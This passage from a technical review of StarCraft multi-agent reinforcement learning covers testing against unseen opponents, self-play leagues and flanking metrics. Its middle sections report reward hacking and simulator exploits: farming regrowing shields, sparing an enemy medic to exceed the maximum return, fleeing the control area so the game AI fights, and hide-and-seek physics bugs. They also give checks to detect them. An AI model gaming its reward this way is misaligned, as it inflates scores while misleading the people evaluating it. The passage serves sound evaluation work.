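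$$\sqrt{6^2 - 5^2} \approx 3.3$$

On 5m_vs_6m, a team of five marines has to fight much better than its six opponents to win, which is hard once the opponents have also learned to focus their fire. MAPPO wins 89% of battles on this map in the original SMAC, probably in good part because the default enemy fights poorly. In the mixed-mode tests, no algorithm won more than half its battles on 5m_vs_6m, while the teams did better on 10m_vs_11m. These results fit Lanchester's square law, under which a team's strength grows with the square of its size, so the strengths are 25 to 36 on the first map and 100 to 121 on the second.

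The researchers also tested whether training against varied opponents produces better teams. They trained DOP and QMIX either against the bot alone or in mixed mode, against nine opponents including the bot, then tested both kinds of team against the bot. The mixed-mode teams found a winning strategy sooner on 8m, 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, but the bot was not new to them.

A stricter comparison matched teams from the two arena modes against teams that had trained only against the bot. The arena teams won more often, and those from paired mode did slightly better than those from mixed mode. Longer training in paired mode may explain some of that advantage. The bot-trained teams also faced unfamiliar opponents, so their losses may reflect their own fragility as much as the arena teams' ability to adapt.

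### Separate opponents for training and testing

Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, separated seen and unseen opponents more carefully. They trained teams on three SMAC-HARD maps against a pool of five opponents, then tested them against the same pool ("seen") and a different one ("unseen"). Most of the opponents were frozen teams trained with VDN, QMIX or QTRAN, another value-based algorithm. The table gives median win rates over ten runs, in per cent.

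| Map | Training opponents | Unseen opponents | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 2 VDN, 3 QMIX | 5 QTRAN | 99 | 89 |
| 2s3z | 2 VDN, 3 built-in AI (level 8) | 2 QMIX, 3 built-in AI (level 10) | 98 | 98 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 VDN, 2 QMIX | 5 QTRAN | 100 | 86 |

In SLICR, each agent uses a network to compress its own history into 32 numbers. During training, other networks use those numbers to reconstruct what the enemies observe and do, and to predict their next five actions. The numbers therefore describe how the enemy fights, and the agent's policy takes them as input. In test battles, the agent needs only its own history. The reward comes from a formula in strategy logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every enemy strategy, the allies have a strategy that wins".

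The researchers compared SLICR with LIAM, an older method that also models its opponents. On 3s_vs_3z, LIAM won about 40% of battles against seen opponents and hardly any against unseen ones.

SLICR did almost as well without its model of the enemy. That version won 87%, 92% and 87% of games against the unseen opponents on the three maps, compared with 89%, 98% and 86% for the full version. The reward contributed more to SLICR's advantage. On 3s_vs_3z, replacing its reward formula with SMAC's usual shaped reward lowered the win rate against unseen opponents by up to 35 percentage points. The formula compares the health each side loses, while SMAC's default reward ignores allied losses, so the formula may have taught the Stalkers to protect themselves, which helps against any opponent.

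Some of the unseen opponents may also have been familiar to the agents. On 2s3z, three of the five were the built-in AI at a higher difficulty level, and Michalski and colleagues found that this setting had no effect in the original SMAC. If the same holds in the version that Rafieioskouei and colleagues used, their agents had already trained against those three. The QTRAN teams on the other two maps are a better test, although QTRAN was one of the weaker value-based algorithms in the StarCraft arena.

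### Self-play and pools of past opponents

If a team can train against itself, nobody needs to write or collect opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define self-play in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as an agent learning by interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the learner does, so the battles stay challenging.

Playing only the latest copy can lead in circles. Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that trains only against its latest version may move from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet the learner ends where it started. A pool of earlier versions changes what the learner is trying to beat. If $\sigma_j$ is the share of games against policy $\pi_j$ in the pool,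 and $u$ is the payoff, the learner looks for the best response to the whole mixture:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\sigma) = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j \sigma_j\, u(\pi, \pi_j)$$

OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight. A copy of the same network controlled each hero on its team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against a pool of older ones. It played more often against the older versions that it still lost to.

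Playing 20% of games against older versions would not break the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the latest version always plays paper, and the games against older versions are split evenly among the three moves. The learner then meets paper in 86.7% of games and each of the other moves in 6.7%. Scissors earns 0.867 − 0.067 = 0.8 points per game, paper earns 0 and rock loses 0.8, so the learner still switches to scissors. In a battle game, however, a policy can observe the opponent before committing, and it can learn a different answer to each one. It then does worse against older versions if it forgets how to answer them.

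In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a match with a restricted set of heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The public games are the better test of generalisation because thousands of people could look for weaknesses.

DeepMind's AlphaStar went further and trained opponents whose whole purpose was to find its weaknesses. Its league had three kinds of player:

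- **Main agents**, one for each of StarCraft II's races, were the players DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league, with more games against those they found hard to beat. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents.
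- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

Frozen copies of all three stayed in the league as opponents. The exploiters were periodically reset to a network trained on human games, so that they would search for new weaknesses instead of refining an old attack. Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play also produced a strong agent, but it was more likely to forget how to beat its earlier versions.

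An early version of AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in December 2018. A month later, MaNa beat a newer version that had trained for only a week and had to move the camera as a human does. AlphaStar reached the game's top league later in 2019. Because it controls each army centrally, its training league is evidence about handling unfamiliar opponents, not about cooperation between separate agents.

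A team trained by self-play can still overfit to the opponents in its pool. If no version in the pool ever kites, the team gets no practice against kiting, and the two sides can grow stronger against each other without learning to counter it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists heavy computing requirements and convergence on inferior strategies among the method's limits. Self-play is also harder to set up in SMAC because many of its battles are unequal. In a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, neither side can train against a copy of itself, so each needs its own team and its own pool. Scripts and teams trained by other algorithms can widen the pool, as in the arena's mixed mode, but some opponents must be kept out of it for testing.

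### What a loss to a new opponent means

A team may lose to an unfamiliar opponent because that opponent is stronger, rather than because the team overfitted to the one it trained against. On SMAC-HARD's version of 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO won none of its black-box battles, but MAPPO teams that trained against the new scripts for 10 million steps won only 6%. On 2m_vs_1z, every algorithm scored zero in both tests. Results on these two maps are therefore almost useless for measuring overfitting, while the gap between 99% and 0% for QMIX on MMM is highly informative.

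A fair test needs three win rates for each map: the team's win rate against its training opponent, its win rate against the new opponent, and the win rate of a second team trained against the new opponent with the same algorithm and amount of training. The third estimates how well the first team could have done against the new opponent. If neither team does well, testing a strong scripted team can show whether the battle is winnable.

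Even a large gap between results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents doesn't show that the team lacked coordination. Ten Marines may agree on their targets and still send the wounded one in the wrong direction because the new enemy picks its targets differently. To check whether coordination failed, a researcher can repeat the focus-fire and overkill counts in the battles against the new opponent, and again replace what one agent sees of another. If the agents still respond to each other and waste few shots, they were coordinating and lost for another reason, such as poor positioning. If their fire scatters as soon as the enemy behaves differently, their coordination depended on how the old enemy behaved.

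## Looking for exploits of the reward and the simulator

Testing a team against new enemy scripts leaves the reward and the game engine unchanged, so a team can pass every such test and still owe its results to a quirk in the reward or the engine. Its agents may be relying on a rule of the game that human players also use, such as the reload time that makes kiting possible. They may be collecting reward for something the designers never meant to reward, or relying on an unintended side effect of how that particular engine computes movement and combat.

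An exploit doesn't automatically refute a claim of coordination, because agents can work together to use a bug. It casts doubt on the claim if it explains the behaviour without any teamwork, or if the claim is about StarCraft battles in general and the behaviour works in only one program.

### Tricks that human players would recognise

Some of the tactics Michalski and colleagues saw in SMAClite, their open-source remake of SMAC, are ordinary good play. On 2s_vs_1sc, two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a powerful defender that cannot move. One Stalker draws its attacks until it is nearly dead, then backs away so that the Spine Crawler turns to the other. On 3s5z, the whole allied team attacks the enemy Stalkers first because they deal damage faster than the Zealots. Allied units low on health retreat while teammates take the hits.

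These tactics depend on ranges and damage figures that apply to any player, so they count in favour of the team. The descriptions are the researchers' own interpretation of one trained team per map, chosen from algorithms that did well on that map. They show that a team could use these tactics but don't measure how often it did.

*Luring* is closer to the border between tactic and exploit. On a map where the enemy has 24 Zerglings, *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents drew out a few at a time and killed them while keeping their distance from the rest. Human players split armies this way too, but a human opponent would soon send the other Zerglings. The paper suggests giving the enemies unlimited sight, which would show how much the tactic depends on their passivity.

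### Shields that regrow and a medic left alive

The shields of Protoss units regrow when nobody attacks them for a while. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, the SMAC paper's lead author, SMAC teams learned to leave Protoss units alone when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and then shoot the shields down again. He described this to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who included it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning.

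Suppose an enemy's shield holds 50 points and the reward counts each point of damage. A team that repeatedly depletes the shield and lets it regenerate earns 50 points per round before scaling. Four rounds therefore earn as much as the 200-point bonus for victory, which the team can still collect at the end.

The shots in such a battle may be well coordinated, since the agents must all hold their fire on the same unit to avoid delaying its shield's regrowth. But each agent can see the enemy's shield, so the team would also behave this way if every agent had simply learned to spare enemies whose shields are down. The exploit is not focus fire, because the team does not keep attacking until the enemy dies, but a program that counts only how many units share a target would still give it a high score.

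SMAClite's version of the exploit involves the enemy's Medivac on MMM2, which can heal its teammates but not itself. A team trained with MAPPO attacked the heavily armed Marauders first and killed the Medivac last. At times the team stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the Medivac could heal them. Its average return was 24.63, above the intended maximum of 20.

With StarCraft II's standard health values, the enemy army on MMM2 has 885 health points, and the reward formula divides by 885 + 120 + 200 = 1,205. The surplus of 4.63 therefore corresponds to at least

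$$\frac{4.63}{20} \times 1205 \approx 279$$

extra points of damage, almost a third of the army's health. Teams trained with VDN and QMIX also came close to 25 on this map, so the exploit was not one run's lucky discovery.

Every agent on the team has to avoid shooting the healer, because the extra reward stops if even one of them does. Michalski and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with real coordination. But it undermines the return as a measure of how well the team fights, and it would invalidate any claim that the team had learned which enemies are most dangerous to leave alive.

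### What SMAC pays when an enemy heals

Published descriptions of SMAC's reward disagree on how it treats enemy healing. According to Michalski and colleagues, SMAC subtracts each enemy's new health from its old health, so healing reduces the team's reward. The appendix of *UneVEn* (2020), which introduced a method for exploring related tasks, describes a program that sums the changes in enemy health and shields, adds the bonuses for kills, and then takes the absolute value of the total. SMAClite counts only the health that attacks remove.

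The table gives the reward for one step under each rule, before scaling and without kills.

| What happens in the step | Plain subtraction | Absolute value | SMAClite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 damage, no healing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 damage, 5 healed | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 damage, 20 healed | −15 | 15 | 5 |
| no damage, 20 healed | −20 | 20 | 0 |

The absolute-value rule is almost certainly the one in the original SMAC. *UneVEn* names the program's variables and warns that two settings that look equivalent differ because of the absolute value. Samvelyan's anecdote also rules out plain subtraction, because the regrowth would then subtract as much reward as the second round of damage added. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests* lists a proposed code change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched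 the shield exploit, but the proposed change was still open when the list was compiled.

Under the absolute-value rule, enemy shields are worth even more than in the example above. They regrow mostly during lulls, when there is little damage to offset the healing, so a 50-point shield can earn the team 50 points when it regrows and 50 more when the team destroys it again.

Michalski and colleagues are still right about the busiest part of a battle. While the team deals more damage than the enemy heals, every healed point lowers its reward. This may explain why teams on MMM2 treat the enemy healer in opposite ways. In SMAC, an active healer lowers the reward of a team that keeps firing, and the frames that Wang and colleagues printed from that map show a team attacking it first. In SMAClite, healing does not lower the reward and gives the team more health to shoot at.

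The effect of the absolute value depends on the map. *UneVEn* compares VDN and QMIX teams trained with SMAC's default reward and with versions without the absolute value. Results were similar on most maps, and on some the teams did better without it. A researcher can therefore remove this fault with little loss in performance.

Another remedy, from the paper that reported the luring, is to give no reward for damage to health that has regrown. SMAX, which *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced, avoids much of the problem because its Protoss units have extra health instead of shields and its Zerg units do not regenerate.

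### When the game's own AI does the fighting

An exploit found early in SMAC's development raised rewards without the agents learning to coordinate. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards rose as the researchers had hoped. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which fights fairly well, then took over and fought for them.

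Samvelyan and colleagues closed this loophole by changing what happens at the boundary. Before the fix, a replay could have shown competent focus fire that a shot-counting program would have credited to the agents. Comparing each agent's logged actions with its unit's reload times would have revealed the error, because a unit that fires without an attack order from its agent is being controlled by something other than that agent.

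### From SMAClite to StarCraft II

Michalski and colleagues tested whether SMAClite demands the same skills as SMAC by moving trained teams from one to the other without further training. For each map, they compared the team's first saved version, from the start of training, with its last. The final column gives the return in SMAC as a share of the return in SMAClite.

| Map | Algorithm | First version in SMAC | Last version in SMAC | Last version in SMAClite | Share kept |
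|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 0 | 11.4 | 16.22 | 70% |
| 3s5z | VDN | 3.09 | 8.96 | 20 | 45% |
| MMM2 | MAPPO | 1.87 | 6.70 | 24.63 | 27% |
| corridor | MAA2C | 3.35 | 4.48 | 20.25 | 22% |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL | 3.13 | 9.33 | 18.1 | 52% |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C | 18.97 | 19.84 | 19.14 | 104% |

Michalski and colleagues point out that the return in SMAC rose with training on every map and about tripled on several. They conclude that the two environments require similar skills and that agents can be trained in one to play in the other.

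The comparison sets a low bar, however, because the first version of each team had barely trained. A team with almost any useful habit, such as shooting at enemies instead of wandering, would beat it. On corridor, each Zergling killed is worth 35 points for its health and 10 for the kill. A return of 4.48 is therefore equivalent to killing about six of the 24 Zerglings, and the untrained team's return was already equivalent to killing between four and five. The same team in SMAClite scored slightly above the intended maximum.

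The return held up on only one map, bane_vs_bane, and that map offers the least support. Both armies there include Banelings, which explode and can kill several Zerglings at once. The barely trained team already scored 18.97, so training could add almost nothing that the change of engine could then take away.

Part of the drop on MMM2 comes from the scoring rule, because SMAC subtracts healing during a fight and SMAClite does not. The table also reports only average returns, not win rates, for one trained team per map. It is good evidence that these tactics do not transfer fully, but weaker evidence of how well any single skill transfers.

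### Why kiting depends on animations and surrounding on collisions

In StarCraft II, damage lands a moment after the attack animation begins, so a target that gets out of reach in between can escape the hit. Michalski and colleagues give the delay as 0.238 seconds for a Spine Crawler and about 0.119 seconds for a Stalker. The example Marine in their paper moves at 3.15 distance units per second, so it would cover 0.75 units while a Spine Crawler prepares its strike.

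SMAClite has no attack animations, so hits are instant. Michalski and colleagues believe this makes kiting much harder, and that this explains why the best team on 2s_vs_1sc had an average return of only about 15, when many algorithms easily reach 20 in SMAC. They saw a similar but smaller gap on 3s_vs_5z.

SMAC's agents choose an action only every half second of game time, which is too slow to react to an attack animation that lasts a quarter of a second. A Stalker can dodge a strike only if it is already moving when the strike begins, so the agents learn a rhythm of shooting and retreating that fits the delays in one engine. This is a real StarCraft tactic, since human players rely on the same delays, but in another engine the same rhythm can leave a unit in reach too long or make it retreat earlier than it needs to.

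SMAClite's Stalkers kited less carefully once only a few Zealots remained, probably because the default reward has no penalty for dying.

Surrounding an enemy depends on how units get past each other. SMAClite uses Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), in which each unit works out the smallest change of velocity that avoids a collision with its neighbour. It then makes half of that change, assuming the neighbour will make the other half. If a standing unit followed this rule, an enemy could push it aside by walking at it, and no wall of units would hold. Michalski and colleagues therefore changed the method so that standing units never give way and moving units make the whole adjustment.

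With that change, blocking works, and on corridor the six Zealots learned to form a line that kept the Zerglings crowded in front of it. But ORCA is a general collision-avoidance method, and SMAClite's units cannot plan a route. Michalski and colleagues report that StarCraft II's Zerglings were much better at getting round the same line, which is the most likely reason the return fell from 20.25 to 4.48.

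The Zealots learned to stand side by side, and the line reduced the damage they took. This supports the claim that they learned to block in SMAClite, but not that they learned to hold off Zerglings in StarCraft, because part of their success came from enemies that could not find their way around the line. Counting how many Zerglings can attack at once in each engine would show how large that part was.

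### Hide-and-seek and other simulators

The best-known engine exploits come from a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built at OpenAI, and Dharna and colleagues also describe them. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start and earned reward for staying out of sight, while the seekers earned reward for finding them.

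In the earliest version, the space had no edges. The hiders grabbed a wall, ran backwards behind it for the rest of the game, and always won. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then learned the kind of tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked the entrances to their rooms and locked the blocks in place, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

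Then the agents learned to exploit faults in the simulated physics. A seeker could move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the game.

Removing the ramps is a sensible plan that helps the whole team, and hiders could divide the work, so the bug doesn't show that they failed to cooperate. But the plan would be useless anywhere with solid walls. The Zealots' line on corridor was also a reasonable idea that needed a particular program to succeed.

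Exploits in a battle are harder to notice. Anyone watching can see that a person riding a box is odd, but a team that holds its fire for a few seconds looks cautious, and a team that kills the healer last seems to have made a minor mistake.

Exploits are a greater risk when teams train inside a learned simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom* and then trained a player inside the imitation. In early experiments, the player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game. Some recent methods train StarCraft teams partly on the predictions of such a model, so a high score inside the model needs to be confirmed in the game itself.

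### Checks to run

**The battles with the highest returns are worth watching.** Representative replays tend to miss exploits, which rise to the top when battles are sorted by return. According to WhiRL, calling SMAC's `save_replay()` saves every battle played since the game started, so a researcher can log the return of each and open the top ten, along with any others above 20. The longest battles are also worth watching, because waiting for enemies to recover prolongs a battle.

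**Compare return with wins.** A team can collect only so much in a battle it loses. Without regrowth, the most it could earn is less than

$$20 \cdot \frac{H + 10\,m}{H + 10\,m + 200}$$

where $H$ is the enemy army's starting health and shields and $m$ is the number of enemies. On MMM2 this limit is 16.7, so a lost battle with a higher return must include reward for healing. Dividing the total damage by $H$ gives a second measure that also works for wins. Any value above 1 means that the team damaged some health twice. If return keeps rising during training while the win rate stands still, the team is probably improving at something other than winning.

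SMAC and SMAClite have the same 20-point reward scale but can give opposite rewards for the same event, so the reward rule should be checked in the exact version used. SMACv2 is a separate program and should be checked separately. Retraining with a reward that ignores regrown health then shows whether the tactic persists.

To check whether a team relies on exact details of the engine, a researcher can freeze the team and change one value at a time, such as unit speed, unit size or reload time, by 5%. SMAClite keeps these values in plain text files. It also comes in two versions that use slightly different code to find neighbouring units. Its developers expect the two to behave almost identically, so a team that does well in only one of them depends on very fine details. Researchers can run a similar test with different versions of StarCraft II. WhiRL warns that performance is not always comparable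 between versions, and that the results in the SMAC paper come from version 4.6.2, not 4.10.

A scripted team should fight the same altered battles, because a change can make the battle harder for any team. If the script's win rate drops by five points and the learned team's drops by fifty, the learned team was relying on the old settings. The cause may be an exploit, but a memorised sequence of actions would also fail, so the open-loop test has to come first.

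## Judging claims of flanking and encirclement

Samvelyan and colleagues list attacking from different directions among common micromanagement skills, along with focus fire and kiting. Researchers have since reported flanks, pincers and encirclements by trained teams in several games, nearly always based on a replay. Focus fire can be detected from a log of who shot whom, but detecting a flank requires calculating the attackers' angles around their target.

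### Averaging the directions of attack

Flanking means attacking one enemy from clearly different directions at once. To measure it, imagine standing at the target and drawing an arrow of length one towards each unit that is attacking it. The length of the average arrow is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)\right|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the direction of attacker $i$ as seen from the target and $n$ is the number of attackers. If the attackers stand close together, the arrows nearly line up and $R$ is close to 1. Arrows that point in opposite directions cancel out, and $R$ falls towards 0.

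$R$ does not distinguish a pincer from a ring, so it should be paired with the largest angle between two neighbouring attackers. If that angle is under 180 degrees, the target is inside the shape the attackers form, which is a reasonable definition of encirclement.

| Directions of the attackers (degrees) | $R$ | Largest gap (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 0.99 | 340 |
| 0, 90 | 0.71 | 270 |
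| 0, 0, 0, 180 | 0.50 | 180 |
| 0, 0, 180, 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 0, 120, 240 | 0 | 120 |

Units rarely fire in the same step, so the count should include every ally that hits the target within one reload time. Targets with a single attacker should be left out, because their $R$ is always 1. SMAC's global state contains the coordinates of every unit, so anyone with saved logs can calculate both figures without running new battles.

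$R$ also depends on the number of attackers. For attackers in random directions around the target, it averages 0.64 with two attackers, 0.52 with three and 0.40 with five. A team that has lost units will therefore tend to have a higher $R$ than a full one, so comparisons should match the number of attackers.

### Units that spread out by accident

Suppose five Marines stand in a row, one distance unit apart, with an enemy straight ahead of the middle one. When the enemy is six units away, $R$ is 0.97. If the Marines stand still and the enemy walks to within one unit, its movement alone lowers $R$ to 0.66.

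Collisions between units can produce a convincing imitation of encirclement. Ground units cannot overlap, so when six Zealots all attack the nearest Stalker, the first arrivals block the direct path and the rest move around them to find a free place. A ring forms within seconds, and the engine's movement rules are enough to explain it. A learned team should therefore be compared with a scripted team that attacks the closest enemy, in the same engine and from the same starting positions. The term "flank" is informative only if the learned team spreads its attacks more than the scripted team does.

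Starting positions can do the same. A unit that walks straight at a stationary enemy approaches from the same direction all the way, so units that start far apart arrive from different sides. As a second check, a researcher can calculate $R$ around the place where the first volley hit the target, once with the attackers' positions when they fired and once with their positions when the battle began. If the first value is clearly lower, some units left the direct path to attack from the side.

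### When a flank is worth the detour

Agents trained on reward will learn to go round an enemy only if the simulator makes the detour worthwhile. In some war games, a hit from behind does extra damage. StarCraft II appears to have no such rule, since its damage depends on the weapon and on the target's type and armour. Researchers can check this in their version by having a unit shoot a passive enemy from the front and then from behind, and comparing the health lost. Even if there were such a rule, SMAC agents would struggle to exploit it because their observations don't include which way a unit is facing.

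In StarCraft II, the basic gain from spreading out is that more units can attack at once, though the size of the gain depends on the army. If all units are circles of the same size, six can touch a target when they surround it, but at most four can when they all come from one side. Surrounding can therefore raise the damage of hand-to-hand fighters by half.

Small groups of shooters gain almost nothing from flanking. With SMAC's shooting range of six, five Marines standing one unit apart can all fire from full range along an arc of 38 degrees, with an $R$ of 0.97. To do the same in a single rank, 27 Marines would have to spread across 248 degrees around the target. Otherwise they would have to stand in several ranks, with the front ones much closer to the enemy. A learned flank is therefore more likely on maps with large armies.

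Splitting up also risks letting the enemy defeat each group in turn. Under Lanchester's square law, ten units that meet two groups of five one after the other beat both and still have about seven units left ($\sqrt{100 - 25 - 25} \approx 7.1$). Both sides of a pincer therefore have to arrive at the same time, and agents that cannot send messages have to time this from what they see.

SMAC's maps leave little room to flank unseen. According to *HLSMAC*, the standard SMAC layout is 32 by 32, while its own maps are at least 80 by 80. If an enemy in the middle of a 32-wide map has a sight range of nine, as SMAC's agents do, a flanking unit can pass unseen only within a strip seven wide on either side. A team that never flanks on such a map may have learned that flanking there isn't worthwhile.

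*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result outside StarCraft. Simulated drones that learned to catch a fleeing drone with nets seldom surrounded it. Instead, one pursuer rushed in, and two others followed more slowly to exploit a miss. The paper suggests that the pursuers may have relied on their agility, or that the target may have been easy to catch without encirclement because it had to stay in a small space in the middle of the arena.

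Researchers can also measure the local advantage in numbers that flanking is supposed to bring. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) does this on SMAX's version of 5m_vs_6m, using the share of fighting steps in which the attacking allies are at least as numerous as the enemies within their range. After 5 million steps, the paper's new method scored 75%, and two versions of MAPPO scored 33% and 28%. But the new method's return was 0.23, the same as the MAPPO version that scored 28%. Its battles lasted about 40 steps instead of 14, which would fit a team that backs away and picks off enemies as they straggle. Because the score doesn't include angles of attack, a high value could come from either this tactic or flanking.

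### StarCraft maps with surrounding in mind

On SMAC's corridor map, the allied team risks being surrounded, and the blocking line that prevents this is nearly the opposite of a flank. On 2c_vs_64zg, the two Colossi likewise need a position that few of the 64 Zerglings can reach.

A picture of a good position proves little by itself. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take in images and text on StarCraft II battles, without training them for the task. The paper shows a frame from 2c_vs_64zg with the Colossi in a corner and describes the position as a way to use their range while limiting their exposure. But none of the four models in its main comparison won a battle on that map.

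*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) introduces SMAC+, a benchmark built around terrain and tasks with several stages. Height matters because a shot from a hill always does its damage, while a shot from the plain at a unit on the hill does so only half the time. In the three defensive scenarios, the outnumbered allies start on the hill, and the enemy comes from one side or from two. The table gives win rates for three training runs of each algorithm, each tested in 32 battles. "Supply" is the game's measure of army size. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic with full information, and DRIMA is a value-based method that also models how uncertain the return is.

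| Scenario | Enemy comes from | Allied shortfall in supply | QMIX | MADDPG | DRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | one side | 2 | 100, 94, 97 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Armoured | two sides | 6 | 100, 0, 0 | 97, 84, 91 | 100, 97, 100 |
| Outnumbered | two sides | 9 | 3, 0, 0 | 81, 81, 72 | 100, 97, 100 |

The table doesn't show whether the pincer caused QMIX's collapse, because the shortfall also grew and the units changed. Testing a version of the infantry scenario with an attack from two sides would isolate the pincer's effect.

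In the offensive scenarios, the allies have to find the enemy before they can earn any reward, and one map requires a detour or clearing obstacles. DRIMA won 97% to 100% of its battles there. On two harder maps with equal armies, it averaged 95% when the enemies were spread out and 11% when they stood together and could all fire at once. That gap suggests how much an attacker could gain by engaging only part of a group. However, Kim and colleagues report only win rates and did not measure how the learned teams moved. The enemy's approach from two sides and the need for a detour are features of the maps.

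### Stratagems as scenarios

The twelve maps of *HLSMAC* go further and are each built around one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. Several involve getting round an enemy or drawing it away, among them these:

- In *Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao*, eight Hellions (fast flame-throwing vehicles) and six Marines attack an allied base, and seven Zealots are too far away to save it. They are supposed to encircle the enemy's own base, so that the attackers rush home in a straggling line.
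- In *Clamour in the East, Attack in the West*, two Medivacs threaten the enemy's main base while 14 Marines attack the other one.
- In *Secretly March to Chencang*, 16 Zerglings should slip past four Hellbats, either by burrowing or by taking another route, and destroy the base behind them.

Of 21 algorithms, each trained for 2 million steps, two won 100% and 78% of their battles on the first map, and the rest won 1% or less. Seven won any battles on the second map, and five of those won between 72% and 89%.

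In the first two, a trigger in the map file causes the enemy's reaction. When allied units come near a certain base, the whole enemy army goes back to defend it. The Zealots therefore don't need to encircle anything, since a single Zealot that wandered close enough would set off the trigger. An algorithm can learn that walking to one corner of the map makes the later fight easier, which is useful but doesn't involve deceiving an opponent.

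On the third map, an algorithm called RIIT won 93% of its battles, but when the researchers watched the replays, they saw that it did not follow the stratagem. A high win rate is therefore not enough to show that agents carried out the manoeuvre.

The benchmark's own measures of movement don't help either. Besides its count of visits to important targets, it has target directional alignment, which compares a unit's overall displacement with the straight line from its starting point to the target:

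$$\frac{\vec v \cdot \vec t}{\lVert \vec t \rVert^2}$$

Here $\vec v$ runs from the unit's first position to its last, and $\vec t$ from its first position to the target. A Zealot that ends the battle at the target scores 1 whether it walked straight there or went halfway around the map. Both measures track the win rate well on some maps, because winning on those maps requires reaching the target, but neither measures which side the units came from.

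### Learned and evolved teams outside StarCraft

The best descriptions of flanking come from simpler games. In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) trained five guards and five attackers against each other in a game called FortAttack. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort at the top of the map. Any agent can fire a laser that kills an opponent inside a window in front of the shooter, so the direction a guard faces matters. Every agent sees all the others, and each team shares one network.

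The advantage swung back and forth during training. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort. The attackers then came from all directions, and one would get in at the side, so the guards spread out. Next, most of the attackers advanced on the right while one waited on the left and slipped in when the guards were busy. Finally, the guards learned to cover a wider area.

This is a plausible arms race in a game that rewards flanking. The evidence is a set of snapshots taken where the reward curves peaked, with no count of how often each strategy occurred. The attackers start at random places along the bottom, so they would approach from different directions even without a plan. The map also affects $R$, because attackers can approach the fort only from a half circle. Five attackers spread evenly across it would still have an $R$ of 0.48 as seen from the fort.

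The lone attacker on the left is the stronger case, because a unit simply heading for the goal would not hold back. Deka and Sycara show that in one such battle, the attention of one guard's network rose first for an attacker on the right and only late for the one that got through. They could have tested whether the waiting caused the win by replaying the battle many times with that attacker advancing alongside the others.

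*Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams* (Wilson, King and Peterson, 2021) is unusual in comparing behaviour with written definitions. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best teams and recombines them, to evolve teams of simulated robots on a flat map 200 metres square. Tanks could see and shoot, scouts could only see, and artillery could shoot only at targets its teammates had spotted. A team's fitness was based 60% on its win rate and 40% on the robots and energy it had left, so it did not directly reward attacking from any particular direction.

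The researchers then looked for tactics that fit the US Army's or the Marine Corps' definition of combined arms. The Marine Corps definition requires that an enemy who counters one weapon becomes more exposed to another. The researchers found attacks along several lines in all three of their scenarios. In one contest, the northern team sent robots down both edges of the map in a pincer, and the southern team evolved a response in which three tanks overwhelmed the western arm and spotted targets for two artillery robots in the centre.

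The definitions make the claim more precise, but Wilson and colleagues judged by eye whether the behaviour met them and did not report how often it did. The Army's definition requires the combined effect to exceed what the same weapons achieve separately or one after another, which could be tested by having the two prongs attack in turn. Chance is also a serious alternative explanation. In that contest the robots started at random points along an edge 200 metres long, so two of them would be about 67 metres apart on average. If each drove straight at the same enemy across the map, they would arrive from directions roughly 20 degrees apart.

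### Work from 2026

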